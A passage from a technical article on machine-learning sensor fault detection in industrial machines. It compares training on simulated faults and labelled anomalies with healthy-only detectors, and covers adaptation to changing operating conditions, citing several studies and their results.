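| Transformer, fault pretraining | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| XGBoost | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| CatBoost | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Two models and a perfect detector | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.19 |

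By this calculation, fault pretraining lowers average error only if a sensor is faulty more than 53% of the time. For adversarial training the threshold is 86%, and sensor dropout by itself never lowers average error. XGBoost has a lower average error than the undefended Transformer once a sensor is faulty more than 22% of the time. Average error alone is therefore a poor reason to adopt any of the three defences at these settings, although the result can differ for a single dataset, as it does for tyre temperature.

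Harm is often not proportional to the error. A car's steering controller may tolerate a slightly worse estimate all day but not a useless one for two seconds. On the racing data, fault pretraining raised the clean error by about a third and kept the estimate better than a guess under every fault tested. An operator could reasonably accept the higher clean error even if faults were rare.

A higher error on clean data also raises an anomaly detector's alarm limit. If the error rises by 20%, the limit and the model's uncertainty U rise by about as much. The smallest detectable drift, U/(1 − A), then shrinks only if the training lowers the auto-sensitivity A enough to raise 1 − A by more than 20%. Lowering A from 0.5 to 0.4 would leave the smallest detectable drift unchanged. If A is below about 0.17, even reducing it to zero would not offset the higher error. The nuclear plant model with an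 average sensitivity of 0.09 would therefore become worse at detecting drift, whereas the one that hid 71% of the fault in a pressurizer sensor could improve a great deal.

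## Do simulated faults make a better detector than healthy data alone?

Corrupted-input training teaches a model to correct simulated faults. Engineers can instead label the altered readings as faulty and train a model to tell them from healthy ones. If the first of the three thermometers is wrong and the readings are (3, 0, 0), the target in corrupted-input training is (0, 0, 0). With labels, the target is "faulty", or perhaps "bias in sensor 1". Labels can therefore help with detection and isolation but not with accommodation, because they don't include a value to replace the faulty reading.

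### How a detector learns from labels

The simplest model of this kind is a classifier, which outputs the probability that a set of readings is faulty. With enough data, it learns to compare two densities, h₁(x) and h₂(x), which measure how common the readings x are in the healthy data and in the faulty examples, respectively. It raises an alarm when h₁(x)/h₂(x) falls below a limit.

Other detectors start from a healthy-only method and add a few labelled anomalies. Deep SVDD trains a network to map healthy data close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score. Its extension, Deep SAD, also pushes labelled anomalies away from the point. Engineers can similarly train an autoencoder to reconstruct healthy data well and anomalies badly. That autoencoder would be a poor source of replacement readings, because it is trained to produce wrong output when the input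 is faulty.

The choice of examples determines where the boundary between healthy and faulty lies. Suppose the residual of a bearing thermometer follows a bell curve around 0 °C in healthy operation, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The engineers simulate only sensors that read too high, with residuals around +4 °C and the same spread. The table compares three detectors, all set to a false alarm rate of 0.27%. For the last one, the engineers add an equal number of random anomalies, spread evenly between −10 and +10 °C, to the simulated faults.

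| Training data | Alarm when the residual is | Detects faults around +4 °C | Detects faults around −4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy only | below −3 or above 3 | 84% | 84% |
| Healthy and faults around +4 °C | above 2.78 | 89% | 0% |
| The same, plus random anomalies | below −3.35 or above 2.83 | 88% | 74% |

Training on simulated faults makes the classifier slightly better at detecting similar faults but useless for detecting faults in the opposite direction. A residual of −6 °C almost never occurs in healthy operation, but it is even rarer among the simulated faults, so the classifier labels it healthy.

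### When known faults hide unknown ones

The strongest argument for healthy-only training is that engineers can record healthy operation but cannot collect a representative sample of faults that have yet to occur. *Implicit Supervision for Fault Detection and Segmentation of Emerging Fault Types* (Arias Chao, Adey and Fink, 2020) calls this an open-set problem, because neither the number nor the nature of the faults is known when the model is trained. The paper notes that supervised classifiers often do poorly under these conditions.

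Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured how much unrepresentative examples can harm a detector. They trained detectors on normal data alone and on the same data plus one kind of labelled anomaly, then compared how many anomalies of each kind the detectors found at a fixed false alarm rate. The tests covered images of clothing, satellite data and misuse of mobile phone frequencies.

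The labelled anomalies did more harm when they closely resembled normal data. In one such test on the phone data, Deep SAD's detection rate rose from almost zero to over 93% for the labelled kind of anomaly and a similar one, but dropped by more than 50% for two different kinds. When the labelled anomalies were very unlike normal data, detection of other anomalies worsened only slightly. Mixing both sorts helped overall, but in the clothing data it still made trousers harder to detect as anomalies.

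That pattern is a problem for sensor monitoring because engineers most want help detecting small biases and slow drifts. Large faults are easy to detect without examples. Small biases and slow drifts are closest to healthy data, so they are the most likely to bias the detector when used as training examples. However, Ye and colleagues did not test sensor faults, and engineers who simulate faults can include many kinds rather than one.

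*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) shows the same bias with coloured digits, counting red digits and the digit one as normal and everything else as anomalous. A classifier trained with only the blue anomalies reached a ROC AUC of 75%, apparently because it learned to look for blue. One trained with a broad collection of unrelated images reached 98%.

### Examples that cover more of the space

Training on a broad collection of unrelated data is called outlier exposure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that it significantly improved the detection of unseen anomalies in images and text. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general objective, which in simplified form is

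average of L(x) over normal data + λ · average of L_OE(x′) over outliers.

L is the model's ordinary loss, L_OE penalizes the model for treating an outlier as normal, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The outliers only have to show the model that much of the space outside the normal data is abnormal, so they don't have to resemble the anomalies that will occur later.

Images and text are abundant, but an engineer monitoring a gearbox has no comparable supply of unrelated gearbox readings. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) notes that the method does not solve every problem, particularly when normal data are very diverse or anomalies very subtle. Machines that run under many loads and have slowly drifting sensors present both difficulties.

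Random values are an easy substitute for simulated faults. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on healthy patients and on sick patients who all have high blood pressure. It classifies a patient with dangerously low blood pressure as healthy, like the −6 °C residual in the bearing example. The paper therefore adds anomalies drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. The density h₂ then never falls to zero, so a region with almost no healthy data counts as abnormal even if it contains no known anomalies.

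They tested this on records of computer network traffic, training on one kind of attack and testing on that kind and three others. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most attacks with few false alarms.

| Attack | Guessing | Classifier without random anomalies | Classifier with random anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (new) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 |
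| Probing (new) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 |
| Remote access (new) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Privilege escalation (in training) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 |

Without random anomalies, the classifier was worse than guessing on two of the three new attacks. Adding random anomalies improved detection of all three but made the classifier worse at detecting the attack it had trained on. Even one random anomaly for every thousand real training examples gave most of the benefit, with scores of 0.744 for denial of service and 0.651 for probing.

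Across all datasets, random anomalies improved this classifier on 19 of 24 new kinds of anomaly, but improved Deep SAD on only nine. Lau and colleagues conclude that the method generally works less well for detectors with an autoencoder structure. That limits its use in machine monitoring, where autoencoders are common. The main comparison also includes no detector trained on healthy data alone, so it shows how to correct a biased classifier but not whether the result outperforms such a detector.

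Random anomalies also teach a detector little about small sensor faults. If ten thermometers measure the same temperature, a small fault leaves nine readings in agreement and the tenth slightly off. The chance that ten random readings all fall within a band one-tenth as wide as the thermometers' range is about one in 110 million. A detector can therefore learn from random anomalies that empty regions are abnormal, but it would need simulated faults to learn exactly where the healthy region ends. *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) similarly combines several ways of generating anomalies, because a single rule covers too few kinds of anomaly and can bias the boundary.

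### Naming known faults in a diesel engine

Labels are more clearly useful after an alarm, when someone has to decide what to repair. If the likely faults are well known, a model can learn to recognise them from labelled examples.

In the diesel engine study by Dahiya and Gupta, models trained only on healthy data raise the alarm and pick out the suspect sensor. A random forest trained on simulated faults then classifies the fault as one of five types. It combines the votes of many decision trees, and its inputs are summaries of 20 operating points, such as the average error, its variation and the share of readings that are exactly zero. Another model, also trained on simulated faults, estimates how likely the diagnosis is to be correct and withholds it if that likelihood is too low.

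The fault type is hard to recognise from a single operating point because a bias and a burst of noise can produce the same wrong value. In a preliminary test, the classifier identified the type correctly in 42.8% of cases using one point and 92.8% using 20.

Dahiya and Gupta tested the whole system on 31,500 groups of readings with a simulated fault and 2,520 healthy groups, all at engine speeds absent from training. The faults were the same five types as in training but differed in size. The system raised an alarm for 80.0% of the faulty groups and gave a diagnosis for 77.3%. Of these diagnoses, 92.1% named both the sensor and the fault type correctly. The results varied greatly by fault type.

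| Fault | Groups with an alarm | Correct among diagnoses issued | Correctly diagnosed, of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100.0% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Bias | 99.9% | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| Intermittent zeros | 80.1% | 96.0% | 78.5% |
| Scaling | 57.1% | 63.1% | 29.3% |
| Clipping | 25.7% | 65.2% | 18.0% |

Some clipping faults changed no readings, which partly explains the low figures for clipping. The results also depended on which sensor was faulty. When the air-flow reading was wrong by 8%, the system issued 103 diagnoses, and none was completely correct.

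Labels can also reduce false alarms, because the model that withholds doubtful diagnoses learns from healthy groups as well as faulty ones. With groups of ten points, 3.1% of healthy groups raised an alarm but only 0.2% received a diagnosis. The model withheld few diagnoses from faulty groups, of which 75.1% raised an alarm and 70.9% received a diagnosis. With groups of 20, however, it withheld almost no diagnoses, and 6.8% of healthy groups raised an alarm while 6.7% received a diagnosis.

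All the false diagnoses with groups of 20 points came from one of the seven sets of test speeds. Each set had only 31 operating points, so any two groups from the same set shared at least nine. A few points that the healthy model predicted badly could therefore cause false diagnoses in most of a set's groups. The 2,520 healthy groups are far from independent tests, so the 6.7% is only a rough guide to the false alarm rate on another engine.

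Dahiya and Gupta then tried three kinds of fault that the classifier had never seen: an offset that varied with the engine's load, a stuck reading, and offsets in two sensors at once. The healthy-only models raised an alarm for every group, but the system wrongly assigned 90.2% to 98.5% of the groups to one of the five fault types it knew. The option to withhold a diagnosis did not solve the problem, because the model behind it had also trained only on familiar faults. The unfamiliar faults were fairly large, so the healthy-only models may miss smaller ones.

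### The winning entry in an engine competition

*Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design, which won a 2025 competition in engine diagnosis. The organisers supplied recordings from a real engine on a test bed, two of them healthy and 23 with a fault. In 21 of the faulty recordings, one of three sensors read up to 20% too low or up to 15% too high. In the other two, an open valve created a leak of 4 or 6 mm in the intake manifold, the part that distributes air to the cylinders.

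An autoencoder trained on the two healthy recordings detects faults. Since single errors may be noise, the system raises an alarm only when the autoencoder has flagged 80% of the last seven seconds. Four small networks, also trained on healthy data, then each estimate one quantity from a different set of measurements. The team chose these sets by analysing the engine's equations so that, in theory, each fault would disturb a different combination of the four estimates. Noise and limited data made this unreliable, so the team trained a classifier on the labelled faults to interpret the four networks' residuals.

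On the supplied recordings, the alarm was on for 87% of the time after a fault began, with no false alarms. The classifier gave the correct fault an average probability of 73.8%. Both figures are optimistic because the team tuned the detector, including its alarm thresholds, on 16 of the faulty recordings and trained the classifier on all 23. So labelled faults influenced even the detector, which was trained only on healthy data.

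The organisers scored the entries on a new recording of city driving, with the same three sensor faults and no leaks. The alarm was now on for 91.3% of the time when the engine was healthy. Once triggered, the alarm stays on until the end of the drive, so one early false alarm is enough to produce a figure this high. The system's detection rate was 100%, but that means little if the alarm is already on when the fault begins.

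The classifier, which was trained with labels, transferred better to the new driving than the detector trained on healthy data. Its average probability for the correct fault was 66.2%, down from 77.6% for the same three faults on the supplied recordings. The test included only kinds of fault that the classifier had been trained on.

### A classifier that failed on other vehicles

*Postprocessing of Autoencoder Reconstruction Error for Detection and Diagnostics of Faults*, presented at the 2025 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society, reports a less successful attempt using real failures in rarely driven ground vehicles. Moon, Kohrt and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on healthy data from each vehicle, then trained a random forest to identify the failure from the pattern of the autoencoder's errors.

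Only low coolant, damaged fuel injectors and transmission leaks had enough data from at least two vehicles. For each failure, the classifier was trained on one vehicle and tested on another. It classified about 99% of single samples correctly on the training vehicles but only 45% to 61% on the test vehicles. Taking a majority vote over 200 consecutive samples raised accuracy on the test vehicles to between 77% and 96%.

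These results did not hold up in further tests. When Moon and colleagues tried other vehicles with transmission leaks, the classifier worked for only half of them. They also trained each autoencoder for 5, 10 or 20 more passes through its healthy data. This should have made little difference if the classifier had learned the signature of a failure. But in repeated experiments, at least one of the four versions of the autoencoders produced errors that the classifier misinterpreted.

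A likely reason is that two autoencoders can reproduce healthy readings equally well and still make different errors on a coolant leak. The classifier may therefore have learned error patterns specific to particular autoencoders. Moon and colleagues tried to correct this by scaling every error pattern to the same length and adding slightly altered patterns to the training data. Some classifiers then tolerated the extra training but still did not work consistently on other vehicles.

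The classifier needed examples from more vehicles. More realistic examples would not have helped, because the failures were already real. Majority voting had made the evidence look stronger than it was, since 200 samples from one vehicle are evidence about only that vehicle.

The classifier confused damaged injectors and a low coolant level with each other more often than with transmission leaks, partly because both failures affect the coolant temperature. Damaged injectors change how much heat the engine produces, and a low coolant level changes how well the engine gets rid of it.

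### Hot bearing or bad thermometer?

The same ambiguity can arise between a broken machine and a broken sensor. In the wind turbine example from the beginning, the residual of +10 °C fits both a false reading and an overheating bearing. More training data cannot separate the two if this residual is the model's only input.

In a real case from the engine competition, a classifier was given a recording of a 4 mm leak. It gave an average probability of 33.6% to a leak and 33.7% to a fault in the air-flow sensor. Air that enters or escapes through the leak has not passed the sensor in the normal way, so the sensor's correct reading no longer fits the pressure in the manifold. The classifier could not tell the two faults apart even though it had trained on this recording with the correct label. For the 6 mm leak, the probabilities were still close, at 34.7% for a leak and 31.0% for a sensor fault.

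Other sensors can provide the missing evidence, but spillover can make that evidence misleading. In an invented example, an overheating bearing warms the nearby oil by 3 °C, while a false bearing reading leaves the oil unchanged. The model's estimate of the oil temperature rises by 3 °C whenever the bearing reading rises by 10 °C. The model estimates the bearing temperature from only the load and the weather.

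| | Thermometer reads 10 °C too high | Bearing is 10 °C too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing residual | +10 | +10 |
| Oil residual, if the estimate uses the bearing reading | −3 | 0 |
| Oil residual, if the bearing reading is hidden | 0 | +3 |

If the oil estimate uses the bearing reading, an engineer who sees a large bearing residual and no oil residual would be wrong to blame the bearing thermometer. Hiding the bearing reading from the model makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the oil residual then shows only whether the oil is warmer than expected.

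Further checks depend on physics rather than on the model:

| Check | Thermometer reads too high | Bearing is too hot |
|---|---|---|
| A second thermometer on the bearing | disagrees | agrees |
| Speed of the rise | can jump in an instant | gradual, because metal takes time to heat |
| A higher load | a constant bias stays the same | the excess usually grows |
| A stopped machine that has cooled down | still reads 10 °C too high | reads the air temperature |

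None of these checks is conclusive alone. A drifting sensor also changes gradually, and two thermometers on the same cable can fail together. A sensor that reads 20% too high is off by 12 °C at 60 °C but only 2 °C at 10 °C, so its error shrinks when the machine cools, as real overheating would.

A classifier could learn to combine such clues, but it would need examples of damage as well as sensor faults. Damage is harder to simulate because it changes several readings together and over time, whereas adding 10 °C to a recording imitates a biased thermometer well enough. Arias Chao and colleagues used a dynamic model of an aircraft engine to generate 17 types of fault, and the competition's organisers physically opened a valve. Many plants have no such model and cannot damage a machine to obtain data.

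### When a replacement hides the damage

Mistaking a real machine fault for a sensor fault does the most harm when the system replaces suspect readings automatically. If a bearing reaches 95 °C and the system substitutes its healthy estimate of 61 °C, a safety cutoff set at 90 °C won't stop the turbine. A model that estimates healthy values more accurately will make the false reading more convincing.

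Dahiya and Gupta's fuel correction did well in a test that did not cover this danger. Their procedure replaced 7,803 of the 11,591 fuel readings that simulated faults had changed, and it left all 82,804 unaffected readings alone. But the engine was healthy throughout, so the test contained no unusual fuel reading that was correct. Real damage can produce such readings. In a truck test that Dahiya and Gupta cite, air intake malfunctions raised fuel consumption by 16% to 43%. If the procedure treated the high readings as a sensor fault and replaced them, the records would omit the extra fuel and the carbon dioxide from burning it. Whether this would happen depends on how the malfunction changed the other readings. Dahiya and Gupta warn that an alarm does not confirm a sensor failure.

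The decision to replace a reading should depend on the cost of each mistake as well as on the more likely cause. Suppose that acting on a false temperature causes an unnecessary shutdown costing €5,000, while hiding a real fault destroys a gearbox worth €300,000. If p is the probability that the bearing is really overheating, replacing the reading is cheaper on average only if

p × 300,000 < (1 − p) × 5,000,

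which means p must be below 1.6%. At these invented costs, a diagnosis that is right 92% of the time would be nowhere near good enough.

Some systems must respond to a sensor fault before anyone can inspect the sensor. In NASA's turbofan tests, a drifting speed sensor made the real engine speed rise until the system switched to the estimate. In such cases, the controller can use the estimate to keep the machine running, but the system should still raise the alarm, store the original reading and leave that reading connected to any safety shutdown.

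## What happens when healthy operation itself changes?

A large residual can also come from a change in healthy operation. A machine may carry a heavier load than in the training data, run through its first winter, switch to a new product or receive a new bearing. Its readings then differ from the training data even though every sensor is correct and nothing is damaged. A lasting change of this kind is a distribution shift. The new readings are out of distribution for a model trained only on healthy data, just as faulty readings can be, and usually cause a false alarm. The winning detector's false alarm on the city drive in the engine competition may be an example.

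A change in healthy operation and a sensor fault need different remedies. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) recommends replacing the sensors if they have degraded, but collecting more data and retraining the model if the environment is new. An operator who confuses the two may replace a working sensor or retrain the model on faulty readings.

### Why simulated sensor faults do not help

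Training on corrupted inputs teaches a model to undo changes. This is right for a sensor fault, where the model should output the unaltered value, but when healthy operation itself shifts, the model should output the new reading.

Suppose a repair changes the flow of cooling air, so that the spot measured by the first of the three thermometers is now 2 degrees cooler. The readings are (−2, 0, 0), and all three are correct.

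| Model | Estimates | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder, healthy-only training | −0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | −1.33, 0.67, 0.67 |
| Ideal model trained on single-sensor faults | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, 0 |
| Correct model of the repaired machine | −2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model trained on sensor faults has the largest false residual. It receives the same input as it would if sensor 1 had a bias of −2, so more training of the same kind cannot help. If the system also replaces suspect readings, it will keep overwriting a correct temperature with the one from before the repair.

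Most changes in operating conditions affect many sensors' readings at once. A heavier load raises a motor's current, bearing and oil temperatures, and vibration, each by a different amount. A model learns those amounts only for the loads in its training data, and simulating a fault in one sensor at a time never produces such a pattern. Adding load changes to the simulated faults would make matters worse, because the model would be trained to reconstruct the readings at the old load. The model needs healthy data from the new conditions, or another way to determine what readings are healthy there.

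### A separate model for each product

If a plant switches between a few known modes, engineers can train a model for each. Islam and Carden (2026) tried this in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, using the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that has been a benchmark for three decades. The plant makes two products, G and H, in mass ratios of 50/50, 90/10 or 10/90. Islam and Carden trained a separate autoencoder for each mode on healthy data from that mode, and set its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of its reconstruction errors on healthy data. In use, the system selects the autoencoder and threshold for the current mode.

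Separate models are meant to avoid the problem in the earlier two-pump example, where a single model also reproduced mixtures of the two modes. They performed about as well as a single model on standard measures, but in a special test they caught every scenario, while the single model missed 77.8%.

That test used recordings of the plant changing modes as stand-ins for cyberattacks. A model trained on one mode should reject such readings, but it would also reject them during a planned changeover. The thresholds are also tight. If 5% of healthy readings exceed them, a plant that takes a reading every three minutes has about 24 false alarms a day.

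Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, propose modelling the changeovers between operating conditions too. Each condition has its own region of normal readings, and learned functions describe the healthy path from one region to the next. The system could then distinguish a planned changeover from a fault. They have not tested the changeover modelling. Their experiments on the Tennessee Eastman Process used fixed operating conditions and a single reconstruction model, which reached an average ROC AUC of 0.77 over 20 faults.

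### Estimating one kind of sensor from another

A model may cope with an unfamiliar load if it relies on relationships that stay the same as the load changes. In *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) look for such relationships between different kinds of sensor, for example by estimating a motor's vibration from its electric current and speed. They hope the link between current and vibration changes less with load than either signal does alone.

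Each kind of sensor has its own encoder. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each input, combines the encodings of all kinds except the one to be estimated. A decoder then reconstructs the excluded signals, like a virtual sensor for the whole group. The squared residual is the anomaly score.

The main test used a 5.5-kilowatt electric motor with one broken rotor bar. Jensen and colleagues trained their method on healthy data at 0% and 25% load and tested it at five loads. They compared it with an autoencoder that used only the best single type of sensor and with a model that combines all the signals at its input. The table shows the ROC AUC.

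| Load | In training | Cross-modal | Best single kind | Signals joined at input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | yes | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 50% | no | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.994 |
| 75% | no | 0.870 | 0.428 | 0.782 |
| 100% | no | 0.605 | 0.235 | 0.426 |
| All loads pooled | | 0.871 | 0.741 | 0.714 |

At full load, the single-kind autoencoder gave the healthy motor a higher anomaly score than the damaged one in about three-quarters of comparisons. The cross-modal model degraded much less, but its score of 0.605 is still close to guessing. Full load was difficult anyway, since the model reached only 0.730 there even when trained on all five loads.

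The advantage appeared only when the new loads were outside the training range. When Jensen and colleagues left out 25% and 75% load from training but kept 0%, 50% and 100%, the three methods had nearly the same pooled scores (0.877, 0.872 and 0.864). Recording healthy data at the extremes of the operating range may therefore improve an ordinary model as much as changing the method would.

### A threshold for each operating condition

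In the same study, the cross-modal model ranked readings well under each condition but failed when a single threshold had to work for all of them. The data come from IMAD-DS, a public dataset for testing anomaly detection under distribution shift. It contains sound, acceleration and rotation signals from a small brushless motor, recorded at different speeds and levels of background noise. The model's ROC AUC was between 0.86 and 1.00 at each of 14 speeds, but only 0.68 when Jensen and colleagues pooled the speeds.

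Suppose a healthy motor scores 1 at low speed and 3 at high speed, while a damaged one scores 2 and 4. The damaged motor scores higher at each speed, but no single threshold separates the two motors at both speeds, because the healthy motor at high speed scores higher than the damaged one at low speed. Using a threshold of 1.5 at low speed and 3.5 at high speed would solve the problem.

Jensen and colleagues therefore keep a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the healthy scores for each operating condition. A new score s goes through two checks:

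- If s > μ + kσ, the system raises an alarm.
- If s ≤ μ + gσ, where g is no larger than k, the system treats the reading as healthy and updates the mean to (1 − α)μ + αs. It updates the variance in a similar way.

The second check keeps large anomalies out of the running values. The constant α sets how fast the threshold follows the scores. When a new condition has no healthy data, the system starts from the average of the known conditions.

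With these thresholds, the system correctly classified 90% of the samples in IMAD-DS, 93% in the broken rotor bar dataset and 94% in a third dataset, from a rotating machine with bearing, alignment and balance faults. It achieved the last two results even though the training data did not include the higher loads.

The method requires a known operating condition from a fixed list, so it does not cover continuous changes such as the weather. It also assumes the machine is healthy when it enters each new condition. A bearing that fails because of a first run at full load would violate that assumption. The team chose the threshold settings by F1 score, which requires labelled faults that many plants do not have.

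### Correcting the estimates from the control settings

*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) handles continuous changes by separating the inputs into two groups. The control variables w are what operators or controllers set, such as the flow of air and water into a plant. The sensor measurements x show how the plant responds. A change in w should not count as a fault, but an unexplained change in x might.

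Their method, called TARD, has two parts. An autoencoder f first learns from plentiful healthy data, taking in both groups but reconstructing only the measurements. Engineers then freeze it and train a small second network h on a few healthy samples from the new conditions. The second network receives only the control variables and predicts how far off the autoencoder will be:

estimate = f(x, w) + h(w).

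For example, if the autoencoder's pressure estimate is 0.2 bar too low whenever the water flow is high, h learns to add 0.2 bar at high flow. In use, h also adjusts to the average and spread of the control variables in each new batch of data. This is a form of test-time adaptation, in which a model continues to change after deployment.

Sun and Fink tested TARD on a facility at Cranfield University that pumps water, oil and air through pipes. Technicians had introduced six faults, most of them gradually. For each fault, TARD received 2,500 healthy samples from the new conditions. The table compares TARD with the same autoencoder without adaptation. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 scores and fault durations, and rounded to the nearest 5%.

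| Fault | F1, no adaptation | F1, TARD | Faulty readings detected | Healthy readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air line blockage | 0.43 | 0.70 | 30%, then 65% with TARD | 5%, then 45% |
| Water line blockage | 0.67 | 0.76 | 70%, then 95% | 45%, then 60% |
| Separator inlet blockage | 0.63 | 0.79 | 45%, then 65% | 0%, then 0% |
| Open bypass | 0.53 | 0.69 | 35%, then 55% | 10%, then 25% |
| Slugging (flow in bursts) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 100%, then 90% | 30%, then 5% |
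| Pressurised two-inch line | 0.94 | 1.00 | 90%, then 100% | 0%, then 0% |

TARD improved every F1 score, but F1 is misleading when most of the data are faulty. The air line was blocked for two-thirds of the recorded time, so an alarm that never switched off would have scored 0.80, more than TARD's 0.70. Much of TARD's gain on that fault came from raising more alarms, both true and false. Sun and Fink conclude that the method keeps false alarms low, which fits the figures for the separator, slugging and the pressurised line but not the other three faults. The separator result is the most convincing, because detection rose by about 20 percentage points with almost no false alarms.

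On a second dataset, PRONTO, which covers 20 combinations of air and water flow, TARD raised the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.69 when part of the flow took a wrong route, and from 0.62 to 0.76 for an air leak. Two older adaptation methods lowered the air leak score, adaptive batch normalization to 0.36 and the other to 0.51. Adaptive batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network to match each incoming batch, so if the batch contains a fault, the network also adapts to the fault.

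TARD avoids that because the part that adapts does not receive the measurements. A drifting pressure sensor therefore cannot change the correction h(w), although its readings still enter the autoencoder and can still cause spillover. The protection also depends on w being correct. At Cranfield, the control variables are readings from two flow meters. If one drifted, TARD would treat the error as a new operating condition and adjust its estimates to match. Sun and Fink did not test sensor faults, so the size of this effect is unknown.

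### Updating the model on incoming data

Other methods retrain the detector on the data it is monitoring. M2N2, an early example, updates the whole network on readings it classifies as normal. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, argue that this leaves out the most useful examples, the healthy readings that set off false alarms. Their method selects alarms whose encodings resemble those of healthy readings that scored high before the model went into service. It treats these as probable false alarms and trains on them, along with some readings that scored in the middle of the normal range. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains only small added networks that adjust its input and output.

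On one server from a public dataset of computer monitoring records, this raised the ROC AUC from 0.719 to 0.867, compared with 0.772 for M2N2. On SWaT, recorded at a water treatment test bed under simulated attacks, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.888 and 0.891.

On that same server, the samples selected for adaptation included 675 of the 943 anomalous samples in the test data. Detection still improved, perhaps because only 3.5% of the selected samples were anomalous and the original network stayed fixed. When Kim and colleagues used the probable false alarms to update the whole network instead, the F1 score on SWaT was 0.22, compared with 0.64 for M2N2.

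Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* that better selection solves only part of the problem. They updated autoencoders using a realistic method, which selected readings with low anomaly scores, and one no plant could use, which selected only readings that the test labels marked as normal. They tested both methods on 180 combinations of nine benchmarks, four training configurations and five random seeds, and counted a gain as clear if the area under the precision-recall curve rose by more than half a percentage point.

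The realistic version clearly improved the score in 27 of the 180 combinations. Perfect selection clearly improved it in 90, but lowered it in 75 compared with no update. Yet in all 180 combinations, the updates reduced the average error on the normal readings used for them.

The two findings are compatible because detection depends on the difference between the errors on normal and abnormal readings. Suppose a healthy reading has an error of 4 and a faulty reading has an error of 6. If an update lowers these to 2 and 1.5, the model is more accurate but now ranks the faulty reading as healthier. The same can happen when a model improves by copying more of its input, which raises its auto-sensitivity.

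The results varied mainly between benchmarks. With perfect selection, results on SWaT improved in every run, by an average of 12 percentage points, while those on Daphnet, which contains movement data from people with Parkinson's disease, fell by nine. Updating can therefore work well on industrial data, but an engineer without labelled faults cannot directly check whether it has worked.

### When slow damage becomes the new normal

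Any detector that follows gradual changes can follow a fault. The thresholds of Jensen and colleagues show how, because the limit is easy to calculate. If the anomaly score rises steadily by r per reading, the running mean trails behind it by r/α. Leaving random variation aside, the gate stays open and the alarm stays silent as long as

r/α < gσ.

If α is 0.01 and g is 2, any rise slower than 0.02σ per reading becomes part of the healthy average. Jensen and colleagues divide their signals into 0.1-second windows. If the system updated after every window, a score that climbed by 10σ in one minute would never set off the alarm. A much smaller α would catch that fault but would still absorb slower ones, and the threshold would take longer to follow a healthy change. The gate therefore protects only against sudden faults, not against slow ones such as wear and sensor drift.

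Their experiments do not test this risk because the damage stays constant, such as one broken rotor bar from start to finish. In a more realistic test that alternated healthy and faulty data, the detector found 99.9% of the faulty samples, but each load began with healthy data and the damage still did not grow. The faults Sun and Fink studied did grow, and most lasted between half an hour and two and a half hours. Their results offer some evidence that TARD does not learn to treat a process fault as normal over that time, but not over the months a bearing may take to wear out.

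Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MORA*, avoid updates altogether. Their model reconstructs the latest readings twice, once from a short stretch of data and once from a longer one. If the longer history gives a smaller error, the system lowers the anomaly score:

score = short error − γ · max(0, short error − long error),

where γ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. With a short error of 10, a long error of 4 and γ of 0.5, the score falls from 10 to 7. The longer history can never raise the score or push it below the long error. Because the model's weights stay fixed, a fault cannot corrupt them, but a slow fault also extends into the longer history and may look like a plausible trend there. Mou and colleagues tested the method on data from computer systems and a satellite, not on worn machines.

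Adapting the model is especially risky when it is used to check sensors. Mou and colleagues list sensor ageing among the causes of normal change, and Kim and colleagues list sensor drift. That makes sense for an operator who cares only about the machine and wants no alarms when a thermometer drifts by a degree. But when operators of a nuclear plant are looking for a calibration error of 1%, drift is the fault they need to find. Once the model has adapted to it, the residual disappears, so detection and isolation fail. Accommodation fails too, because the model's estimate now contains the sensor's error.

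Some methods try to identify the cause of a change before adapting to it. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) describes a method for keeping models of industrial processes up to date. When model error rises, the method checks whether the cause is a new operating condition or abnormal behaviour before it adds another model. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) similarly aims to help models of tabular data learn new normal patterns without learning anomalies. But readings alone cannot always reveal the cause, as the example of the repaired machine whose thermometer reads cooler shows. A technician could check that thermometer against a reference before anyone retrains the model. Engineers could also keep a frozen copy of the original model running beside the updated one. A growing gap between their estimates would show how much the updated model has adapted, but not whether the change it adapted to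 was healthy.

### New conditions and faulty sensors together

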